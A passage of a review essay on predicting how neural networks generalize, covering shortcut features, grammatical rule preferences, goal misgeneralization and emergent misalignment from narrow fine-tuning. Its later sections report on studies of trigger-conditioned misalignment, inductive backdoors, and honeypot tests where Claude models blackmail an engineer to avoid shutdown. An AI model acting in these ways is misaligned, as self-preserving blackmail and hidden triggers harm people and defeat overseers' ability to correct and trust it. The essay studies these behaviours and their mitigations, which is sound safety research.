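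Real datasets also contain more than one shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) lists ten spurious features in MNLI, including three measures of word overlap, negation and the length of the second sentence. Six of them affected the predictions of both architectures tested, and three more affected only BERT. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) used description length to rank shortcuts by comparing datasets that each allowed one. In two collections where the answer is a phrase in a passage, the data were usually easiest to learn when the answer could be found from its position. RoBERTa was an exception on one collection, possibly because it was better than BERT at matching words. The ranking therefore depends on the model as well as the data, and we still can't tell from a list of single shortcuts what a model will do when several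 of them conflict.

### Fine-tuning with rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for its output instead of a correct label. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether extractability and evidence also predict which cue a model uses after this kind of training. They gave GPT-2 the beginnings of film reviews and rewarded it for continuing them positively if the beginning contained a target feature and negatively if it didn't. In one task, the target feature was a high rating at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating.

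The six tasks had ratios from 0.19 to 5.64. Without any spurious-only prompts in training, models earned higher rewards on spurious-only and target-only test prompts when the target feature was relatively easy to extract. Among the three tasks with ratios below 1, those with lower ratios needed more spurious-only prompts in training. Models did well on spurious-only test prompts once such prompts made up 1% of the training data for a ratio of 0.65, 5% for 0.57 and 50% for 0.19.

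Cruz and colleagues also tested target-only prompts. In the rating task, training on more spurious-only prompts raised the reward on target-only prompts, as expected. When the target was a hyphen at the start of the prompt and the spurious feature was an even number of spaces, the model learned the target without any spurious-only training prompts. But in most of the other tasks, training on spurious-only prompts did not teach the model to respond correctly to the target feature alone. The researchers suggest that the model may have treated the three kinds of training prompt as separate cases. It would also fail in this way if it had learned a rule requiring both features.

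The task with a ratio of 0.19 shows another way to do well on spurious-only prompts without learning the target. Its target feature, an even number of spaces, was practically impossible for GPT-2 to extract. When half of the training prompts were spurious-only, the reward on "both" prompts fell sharply, apparently because the model had learned to continue every prompt negatively. This strategy earns a high reward on spurious-only prompts, so the 50% threshold probably doesn't mark the point where the model adopted the target.

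The correlation is based on few tasks, and the researchers discarded runs that did not earn a high reward on "neither" prompts. They argue that engineers would not use such models. The results therefore support the forecast only for runs in which reinforcement learning succeeded.

### More pretraining changes the preference

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, studied how the preference develops during pretraining. They trained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was trained on roughly 30 billion. They paired four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. In one, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". They then scored each model on test sentences where the two features disagreed,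 from −1 if it always followed the surface feature to 1 if it always followed the linguistic feature.

The researchers first checked that each model could learn each feature when nothing competed with it. Most models could, although those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words had difficulty learning two of the linguistic features. When the features competed, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only the public RoBERTa often followed the linguistic feature, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time.

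The smaller models responded differently when a few disambiguating examples were added. The linguistic rule became dominant in the 1-billion-word models when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training examples supported it. The 10-million-word and 100-million-word models needed between 0.3% and 1%, and the 1-million-word models never fully switched to the linguistic rule. The preference also depended on which features were paired. The models showed little preference for sentence length but a strong one for capitalization, and the public RoBERTa usually used a linguistic feature rather than the presence of the word "the".

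Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a model learns to represent a linguistic feature long before learning to prefer it. This fits Lovering and colleagues' findings, because a feature can become easier to extract even after a model can learn it almost perfectly. However, the models differed in more than the amount of training text, since the public RoBERTa also learned from more varied sources and the researchers allowed smaller networks for the smaller datasets.

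A model's preference can fluctuate as pretraining continues. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning to successive checkpoints of a language model. In one test, the model was trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed Python function, then asked to describe the function. The results rose and fell between checkpoints, so a probe of one checkpoint may be a poor guide to the next.

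### Preferences in prompts

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models 16 examples that fitted two rules equally well. For instance, all the examples labeled 1 were positive film reviews and all those labeled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. The models then labeled new texts on which the rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

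The original GPT-3 and a version trained to follow instructions both generally chose sentiment over the topic, length or punctuation of a review. But on tasks with pairs of texts, such as MNLI, the original tended to use superficial features such as word overlap, while the instruction-trained version used the meaning that the dataset was designed to test. The researchers think that the instruction training may have included similar tasks. On comments labeled for toxicity, neither version had a clear preference.

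Changing half of the examples to ones that favored the intended rule helped, but did not always overcome a strong preference. Averaged over the tasks, this change raised the instruction-trained model's use of the less usual feature from 30.5% to 51.6%. Adding a short explanation to each example raised it to 64.3%. Meaningful label words worked well for some features and badly for others. On MNLI, label words that named the text's genre raised the use of genre from 28.7% to 95.5% in one comparison, but label words for length slightly reduced the use of length.

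*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested whether informative examples help models with 30 billion and 235 billion weights. With the same number of examples, accuracy was higher when the examples pointed to a single rule than when several rules could explain them, and the gap generally grew as the number of examples increased from two to eight. The accuracy of larger models therefore still depends on which examples they receive.

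Si and colleagues note that extractability is hard to apply to prompts, since the usual probe requires training. But a similar measure seems possible, because a language model assigns a probability to each label in a prompt given the earlier ones. Researchers could use these probabilities to calculate how many bits it takes to encode the labels for each feature separately. They could then test whether the model uses the feature that needs fewer bits when either could explain the labels.

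### Newer and larger models

BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, the models used in the fine-tuning experiments, are tiny by current standards. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) provides the most direct support from newer models, covering eleven models and 70 relations between facts. The researchers measured how well a linear probe could read a known relation from the pretrained model, then fine-tuned the model on a new relation built on the known one. In MiniCPM5-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, the correlation between readability and later generalization was about 0.93. Readability also predicted generalization better than the model's ability to recall the facts did.

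*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) avoids the rehearsal problem by keeping the model frozen. Its linear probe predicts the answer to a problem from the model's internal state at the equals sign. The probe's score predicted how well models pretrained from different seeds would generalize after fine-tuning. This is a cleaner test of the method, but the models had only six layers, so it doesn't show whether the method works on larger ones.

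Both experiments predict how well a model will generalize from one kind of knowledge. Neither makes two cues compete for the same labels, so a high correlation in either one doesn't replace the test by Lovering and colleagues. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) makes a similar prediction without a probe, by repeatedly sampling a model's answers before fine-tuning. If the correct code for a biological term appeared in any of these samples, the model was more likely to produce it after fine-tuning without having trained on it. But the model generalized this way for only 5.8% of the 379 terms tested.

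A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to pretraining. In *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), probes of eight language models for one geometric property scored 0.718 to 0.739, where 1 is perfect. Probes of the same architectures with random weights scored 0.676 to 0.690. Pretraining raised the score for another property more, by 0.174 to 0.220. Researchers who want to attribute a preference to pretraining therefore need to probe an untrained copy as well.

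Larger models still use shortcuts, although size can change how much. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked models to compare two entities by some numerical property. Surface cues such as the entities' popularity predicted the smallest models' choices better than the numbers those models gave for the property, but the reverse was true for larger models. Fine-tuning can strengthen a shortcut even in a large model. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that it made models, including one with 70 billion weights, rely more on word frequency when judging whether one sentence implies another.

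The training method matters too. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers in which one is preferred, and KTO, which learns from single answers marked as good or bad. A spurious feature accompanied the correct behavior in either 10% or 90% of the data. Performance was often, but not always, worse at the higher rate, and no method was best on every task. Measuring the pretrained model alone can't predict the differences between methods, because all three can start from the same weights.

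A full trial run can take the training method into account and doesn't require engineers to name the shortcut in advance. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model once and find the main direction in which each weight matrix changed. They assume that a spurious factor pushes the weights the same way in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. They then discard the trial model and fine-tune again, blocking changes in those main directions. The method reduced unwanted behavior in models with up to 32 billion weights, but the prediction takes as much compute as the training run it is meant to predict.

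## Can simplicity predict which grammatical rule a network learns?

RoBERTa came to prefer linguistic features only after pretraining on billions of words. Researchers train small networks from scratch on artificial English to find out which grammatical rules networks prefer without such pretraining. The networks are usually trained to turn statements into questions. In English, this means moving an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "can" or "has") to the front, so "The dog has eaten" becomes "Has the dog eaten?"

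Two rules fit this example. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. They disagree when another clause with its own auxiliary interrupts the main one, as in "The dog that can bark has eaten":

- The hierarchical rule gives "Has the dog that can bark eaten?"
- The linear rule gives "Can the dog that bark has eaten?"

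Children use the hierarchical rule by about age five. Yet *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the sentences that would teach it directly make up well under 1% of what they hear. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that people have an innate bias toward rules about sentence structure. Others have argued that a general preference for simplicity would be enough for children to learn the rule. The hierarchical rule might belong to the simplest grammar for the language as a whole, even though the linear rule looks simpler on its own. Unlike the degree of a Boolean rule, the simplicity of a grammar has no standard definition, so any prediction based on simplicity depends on how researchers measure it.

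### Recurrent networks and trees

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, generated sentences from a small grammar with 75 words. A marker at the end of each input specified whether the network should copy the sentence or turn it into a question. During training, the networks had to copy sentences with an interrupted main clause but never turn them into questions, so both rules fit every training question. In the test, the networks had to turn such sentences into questions, and the first word they produced showed which auxiliary they had moved.

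The researchers varied the type of recurrent unit, trying three, and the type of attention, which lets the network look back at the input while it writes the output. The attention chose where to look either by position alone or by position and content. The table shows how often the networks moved the main auxiliary, as a median over 100 random initializations. The missing entry is for a network that failed even in distribution.

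| Recurrent unit | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | – | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

This pattern would be hard to guess from the networks' designs. Part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs comes from whether their internal values are limited, which has no obvious link to grammar. A GRU keeps its values between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's memory values can grow without limit, which makes it easier for the LSTM to count word positions. With attention by position, limiting the LSTM's memory raised its score from 5% to 43%, and removing the GRU's limit lowered its score from 78% to 54%. Scores also depended on the random seed, ranging from 17% to 90% for simple networks with attention by content.

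A second task showed that even the GRU's 78% did not reflect a general preference for hierarchy. The networks had to put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject ("swims"), and the linear rule makes it agree with the most recent noun ("swim"). Every recurrent network without a built-in tree followed the linear rule, with a median score of at most 4%.

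One design learned the hierarchical rule on both tasks, scoring 99% on questions and 94% on tense. It combines words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, following the correct syntax trees of both the input and the output. When McCoy and colleagues gave it trees that branched to the right at every word, the scores fell to 5% and 7%. The design can also learn the linear rule perfectly from questions that follow it, so the correct trees create a preference for the hierarchical rule without ruling out the linear one. Another design, the ON-LSTM, was meant to have a hierarchical bias but had to find the trees itself. It scored 5% on both tasks, which shows that a network designed to favor the hierarchical rule may not learn it.

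### A switch long after training seems complete

In early experiments, transformers also learned the linear rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) that those experiments had stopped too soon. Their training loss was flat after about 10,000 steps, but they continued training to 300,000. When earlier researchers would have stopped, average accuracy on the disambiguating inputs was below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense. It later reached about 80%, with nearly perfect accuracy in several runs. They call this delayed change structural grokking, after "grokking", in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data.

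Whether a network switched depended on its depth. Murty and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 10 layers, using ten seeds for each depth. Most runs at intermediate depths switched, but very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. All depths reached similar training losses, so poor optimization does not explain the failures to switch.

To find a property that separates the successful depths from the others, the researchers measured how closely a transformer's computation resembles that of a tree-structured network. They compared the vector a network computes for a phrase within its sentence with the vector for the same phrase alone. The two should be close if the network builds sentences out of phrases. For each way of dividing a sentence into a tree, they added up the distances between these vectors over the tree's phrases. The sentence's score is the average total over possible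 trees minus the lowest total they could find.

On both tasks, this score was highest at the depth where networks switched most often. Weight size and attention sparsity grew at every depth and did not single out the successful one. The score requires only training sentences, so engineers could calculate it without disambiguating inputs. But it also requires a trained network, and it identifies a good depth rather than the individual runs that will switch. Murty and colleagues also compared only three depths per task, after seeing which had succeeded.

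The training objective also affects which rule a network learns. McCoy and colleagues trained their networks to predict only the output sentence, whereas Murty and colleagues used language modeling, which trains a network to predict every word of both the input and the output. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives on five tasks and found that only language modeling consistently led to the hierarchical rule. Networks trained with language modeling averaged about 76% accuracy on English questions. Language modeling also made a GRU without a built-in tree generalize hierarchically.

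A transformer can contain both the linear rule and the hierarchical rule. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained network that scored 30% on disambiguating questions and switched off some of its attention heads. One choice of heads left a subnetwork that scored 100%, and another left one that scored 0% but was still perfect in distribution. They could still find both kinds of subnetwork late in training, after the whole network had moved toward the hierarchical rule. When they added 10,000 disambiguating examples to the training data, they could no longer find a linear subnetwork.

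### Scoring the grammars

Ahuja and colleagues suspected that language modeling favors hierarchy because a hierarchical grammar is the simplest account of whole sentences, even if it is not the simplest way to choose one auxiliary. They tested this on subject-verb agreement rather than question formation, which involves pairs of sentences and would need a more complicated kind of grammar.

The researchers wrote two grammars by hand. The first is context-free, so it can define a phrase once and reuse it anywhere in a sentence. Its verbs agree with their subjects. The second is regular, so it produces a sentence one word at a time, from left to right. Its verbs agree with the most recent noun. The regular grammar needs separate rules for noun phrases before and after the verb, so it grows faster as sentences become more varied. For the larger dataset, the context-free grammar had 38 rules and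 the regular one had 63.

The score of a grammar G on data D is the logarithm of its posterior probability, leaving out a constant that is the same for every grammar:

log p(G) + log p(D | G).

The first term is the prior, which rewards simplicity:

p(G) = p(|V|) · ∏ₖ [ p(Pₖ) · p(θₖ) · ∏ᵢ p(Rₖᵢ) ].

Here |V| is the number of nonterminals (the symbols for phrases or states), Pₖ is the number of rules that rewrite the k-th nonterminal, θₖ contains the probabilities of those rules, and Rₖᵢ is what the i-th rule produces. A count of n has probability 0.5ⁿ, so each additional nonterminal or rule halves the prior, and its contents lower the prior further. The second term measures fit by adding up the log probabilities the grammar gives to the sentence types in the data, where a type is a sequence such as "determiner, singular noun, verb".

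Ahuja and colleagues scored two other grammars for comparison. One is a memorized list of the sentence types, and the other has a single state and lets any kind of word follow any other. The two training sets had 120 and 12 sentence types, and both rules fit every sentence in them.

| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Fit | Score | Prior, 12 types | Fit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
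| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| List | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −51 | −121 | −172 |

The list has the best possible fit, because it gives each of the 120 types a probability of 1/120 and 120 × ln(1/120) is −574. But the list is very complex, because it writes out every type. The context-free grammar has the best score on the larger set, and transformers trained on 50,000 sentences of these types chose the hierarchical verb form almost 100% of the time. On the smaller set, the one-state grammar has the best score, and the transformers chose the hierarchical form about 50% of the time. Reducing the variety of sentences therefore removed the preference for hierarchy from both the scores and the networks, but did not create a preference for the linear rule.

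### How much depends on writing the grammars down

As Ahuja and colleagues first describe it, the method compares only the context-free and regular grammars. It would have failed on the smaller set, where the context-free grammar is favored over the regular one by 17, or odds of about 24 million to one, but the transformers showed no preference. The prediction matches their behavior only if the one-state grammar is also a candidate. Even then the match is loose, because a one-state grammar ignores word order and so would choose verb forms no better on familiar sentences than on new ones.

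Ahuja and colleagues took the score's formula and the value 0.5 from earlier work on children's language rather than tuning them to the networks, and the relevant rankings held when they varied that value widely. However, the prior also depends on how compactly each grammar is written. The researchers ran a search that repeatedly merged nonterminals whenever this raised the score. On the larger set, the context-free grammar improved from −1006 to −984 and the regular one from −1235 to −1051. The gap shrank from 229 to 67, so most of the original advantage came from the regular grammar being written less compactly than it could have been. The context-free grammar still scored higher, but the search accepts only merges that immediately raise the score, so it may have missed a better regular grammar.

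On the smaller set, merging made the context-free grammar the winner, with a score of −155 against −159 for the regular grammar and −172 for the one-state grammar. But the merged grammar no longer enforced the hierarchical rule, because it also produced sentences that follow the linear rule. This grammar fits the transformers' lack of preference better than the one-state grammar does. So we can't tell which rule the winning grammar contains from its form alone.

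The score also doesn't depend on the network. On the smaller set, transformers with two layers followed the linear rule almost completely, while those with more than four favored neither rule. The data and the grammars were the same in both cases, so the grammars' scores were too.

The choice of hypotheses is less arbitrary in *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), which analyzes transformers trained on sequences from Markov chains. In a chain of order s, each symbol depends on the previous s symbols. With three symbols, a chain of order 1 has 3 contexts and a chain of order 2 has 9. An ideal learner that starts out considering all orders equally likely will still favor a lower order that explains a sequence well, because a higher-order chain spreads its probability over more possible sequences. The researchers know the candidate hypotheses because they generated the training data from them,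 whereas someone has to invent the candidates for English. The analysis also assumes that the transformer has become an ideal learner.

### The mix of training sentences

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) kept the questions in the training data for question formation the same and varied only the statements that the network had to copy. Some statements used center embedding, where a clause interrupts the main one, as in "The dog that can bark has eaten". The others were right-branching, so any extra clause came at the end.

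On each dataset, transformers trained from 50 different seeds all performed perfectly in distribution. No run learned the hierarchical rule for questions when the data had no center-embedded statements to copy, but the networks strongly favored that rule when all the copied statements were center-embedded. The direction of this effect was not a complete surprise, because a linguist had argued in 1980 that children need sentences with an embedded clause to learn English syntax.

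The size of the effect was harder to predict. Replacing just 1% of the center-embedded statements with right-branching ones made networks much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. When 99% of the statements were right-branching, networks reliably learned the linear rule, but when all of them were, networks chose among the four auxiliaries at about chance (25%). The thresholds also differ between tasks. In the tense task, most runs learned the hierarchical rule even when half of the sentences were right-branching.

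Some mixes led to different rules in different runs. With 10% right-branching statements, some runs settled near either 0% or 100% accuracy on the disambiguating questions, and the others never settled. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as the average change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next, so a run that kept jumping between 20% and 80% would have an instability of 0.6. In-distribution accuracy stayed steady throughout. Qin and colleagues attribute the delayed switch that Murty and colleagues found to the same competition, because networks trained on data that favored one rule learned it without a long delay.

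The variety of syntax trees had a separate effect. When the copied statements were all center-embedded but had fewer than 5 different trees, the networks memorized those structures and did not apply the rule to very different ones. With about 5 to 20 trees, training was unstable, and with at least 50, the runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. These boundaries are experimental results that no theory had predicted.

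Qin and colleagues object that the Bayesian account explains neither the delay nor the differences between seeds. The first part seems right, because the score describes an ideal learner and doesn't include training time. A Bayesian learner that drew its grammar at random from the posterior could in principle differ from run to run. But a score difference of only 5 means odds of about 150 to 1, so the grammars would need nearly equal scores to produce an even split. The effect of the data mix is easier to reconcile with simplicity, since more varied embedded sentences also make a reusable phrase more useful in a grammar. Qin and colleagues did not score grammars for their mixes, which would have been a good test of whether the score can predict where the preferred rule changes.

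### Changing the network and using natural text

Different networks learn different rules from the same sentences, so the data can't be the whole explanation. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, gave small transformers a stack, a form of memory that suits nested phrases. In the version that worked best, the stack tracks many possible parses at once. The network has to learn how to use the stack from the sentences alone, without syntax trees.

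Their results also show that scoring only the first word can be misleading. An ordinary transformer gave the main auxiliary an average probability of 65% as the first word of a question, but it gave the complete hierarchical question only 0.5%, compared with 11% for the complete linear one. The two measures therefore favored opposite rules. With the stack, the complete hierarchical question had a probability of 32% and the linear one 2%. These figures are averages over five runs that varied a lot, and on the tense task the transformer with the stack still slightly favored the linear rule. DuSell and Cotterell point out that simplicity always depends on how a learner represents its rules. A grammar score that predicts which rule one architecture learns may therefore not predict which rule another learns.

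Artificial sentences also leave out most of what children hear. Yang and colleagues trained transformers, LSTMs and simpler statistical models on 10 to 100 million words of speech transcripts and simple written texts. They then tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, for question formation and three other constructions that children learn with little direct evidence. The neural networks did better than chance after only 10 million words, but they improved more slowly than children with more text. Yang and colleagues also added three biases, two specific to language and one general. These improved the models' grammar overall, but each helped with only some of the four constructions. Even a bias that makes a network better at English therefore does not reliably predict which rule it will learn for a particular construction.

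## Can anyone predict how a language model will generalize from narrow fine-tuning?

In the grammar experiments, researchers wrote down both candidate rules before they trained a network. Engineers who fine-tune a language model on a narrow task don't have such a list. The model already has many abilities and habits, and many different changes to them would fit a few thousand new examples equally well. Researchers studied a smaller version of this problem in video games, where the competing rules are goals that a player might pursue.

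### An agent that ran past the coin

In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right end, usually ignoring the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for.

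The failure may not show in the agent's score. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels. A policy that chose at random between running right and jumping right got it in 55.5%, by bumping into it by chance.

Langosco and colleagues separate agents with a wrong goal from incompetent ones by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. One is a mixture of agents that each pursue some goal, and the other is a mixture of arbitrary policies. They say an agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and the first mixture makes its path more probable. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when it started from a new square.

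Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese's position varied over quite a large region. It was easy to foresee that varying the reward's position would help, but not how much variation each game would require.

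Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one, or that earn reward more often during training. Both "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" fit this description. To distinguish the two, they made the wall permeable, and the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different goal from the part that chooses actions.

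One result does match an earlier ranking. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then had them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, and Hermann and Lampinen had already found that color was easier to decode than shape in untrained networks. Langosco and colleagues did not use that ranking to predict the agents' choice, though.

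### From insecure code to broad misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported a much less expected case in language models in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). After they fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security vulnerabilities, the models also behaved in toxic and harmful ways on general prompts (*Re-Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Researchers now call any case where narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly "emergent misalignment".

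Models did not change in this way when fine-tuned on either of two control datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, which seems to depend on what the answer implies about whoever wrote it. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, add that when Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger, the misalignment also appeared only with the trigger.

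Some of the same researchers later showed in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) that a small amount of fine-tuning in a narrow context can affect a model's behavior in new contexts. Hunter and colleagues group this work with other research on models that seem to draw conclusions that no single training example contains. They write that researchers have "repeatedly been surprised" by how models generalize.

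The size of the effect is uncertain. Other language models usually judge whether an answer is misaligned, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or the threshold substantially changes the measured rate of misalignment for the same answers.

### Is the broad solution easier to learn?

A model that gives bad advice only about medicine fits a dataset of bad medical advice as well as a model that gives bad advice about everything. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue that fine-tuning produces the broad model, even though the data covers only medicine, because that model reaches a low loss with smaller changes to the weights and is harmed less by small disturbances to them.

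The efficiency argument is a version of the minimum-norm result for linear models. Suppose each medical question activates a general "bad advice" feature with strength 2 and a "bad medical advice" feature with strength 1, and training has to raise the model's output by 1. A weight of 0.5 on the general feature alone would do this, as would a weight of 1 on the medical feature alone. Gradient descent from zero uses both features, with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, which have the smallest sum of squares of any weights that fit. A question about car repair activates only the general feature, with strength 2, but the output still rises by 0.8.

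The outcome depends only on the two strengths. If the general feature had strength 1 and the medical one strength 2, the weights would be 0.2 and 0.4, and the output on car repair would rise by only 0.2. Efficiency therefore predicts broad misalignment only if someone first shows that the general feature is stronger. Researchers can't show this in advance by comparing the weight changes of the two solutions, because they have to train both models first. The account also appeared after Betley and colleagues reported the behavior it explains.

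Later experiments partly support it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset to see whether training could settle on a different solution. They found no strong run that was better aligned on general questions at a similar or lower training loss. We would expect this if a narrow solution is hard to reach, although a search over schedules covers only some of the ways to reach one.

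In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on other subjects. Across many training settings, the rate on a new subject could be predicted from the rate on the training subject, because the two followed a straight line on the same probit scale that Miller and colleagues used for accuracy. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved a model along this line, so these settings reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by weakening what the model learned about the training subject.

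Restricting training to three consecutive layers changed the slope. For medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 16% of do-it-yourself questions, and further training raises the medical rate to 97.7%. The do-it-yourself rate then rises to about 60% with the first slope and about 40% with the second. Training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of subjects.

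So the broad solution's advantage depends on which weights can change. The experimenters know how to narrow the generalization, but it is still unclear why this works. An obvious explanation is that the early layers hold the general feature. Mukherjee and colleagues tested something similar by leaving one model's weights alone and adding an "unsafe" direction to its activations at a single layer. Adding it in the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, and the test did not reproduce the decline in slope with depth.

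### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, look for a direction in the model's activations that represents an unwanted concept and remove it during fine-tuning. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction and h is the activation vector, the model replaces h with h − (h·u)u, which has no component along u. Training then can't lower the loss by relying on the concept. In the numerical example, removing the general feature leaves only the medical one, so training gives it a weight of 1 and the output on car repair doesn't change.

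The method requires engineers to identify the unwanted concept before they know how the model will generalize. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method avoids this but requires a full trial run.

A simpler intervention changes only the prompts. In inoculation prompting, which Hunter and colleagues credit to two groups in 2025, engineers add an explicit request for the bad behavior to each training example. This reduces emergent misalignment. The technique's inventors suggest that the request makes the behavior less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The educational version of the insecure-code data may have been harmless for the same reason.

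### Training on reasons

Developers also need good behavior to generalize. Anthropic tests its Claude models in fictional scenarios called honeypots, which offer the model an unethical way to achieve a goal. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring how often the model took the unethical option in three honeypots.

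| Additional training data | Amount (tokens, or word pieces) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the data with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

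The small effect in the second row is surprising, because every example showed the model refusing an offer much like those in the test. The last row is even harder to explain by similarity, because in the advice data the user has the dilemma and the model only discusses it, whereas in the test the model has to act. The model trained on advice also did best overall in a broader automated audit. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

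Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than demonstrating the behavior alone. But an advice format was not enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, so the comparison of formats also depends on how carefully the answers were written.

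The researchers found these datasets by trying many variants, and they call several of the results surprising. But they then used their explanation, that reasons matter more than examples, to predict that documents about the constitution would help even though they look nothing like the test. Such documents, combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning on tasks targeting harmlessness.

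In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI tried a similar idea and got a different result. Researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AI before its final stages of training. This made the model less aligned in settings close to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and it did not appear in more realistic tests. In those tests, training on documents about aligned AI gave about the same scores as training on the misaligned ones. A developer who had read only one of the two companies' reports would have predicted the other's result incorrectly. The companies used different models, documents and later training, so we can't tell which difference explains the results.

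Another experiment by Anthropic shows more clearly that earlier training can determine how a model generalizes. Researchers first trained two models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one set by a concern for affordability and the other by pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both models on the same dataset of cheese preferences. Each model generalized to the value in its own documents. As in the two-weight model, the new data was consistent with more than one outcome, and earlier training determined which one occurred.

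Despite these successes, the problem is still difficult. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The practical needs Lindsey lists first include anticipating how training will affect a model's alignment. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that their most direct method produced narrow improvements. They acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their better methods work, which limits how well they can predict what those methods will do in new settings.

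### Forecasts made before training

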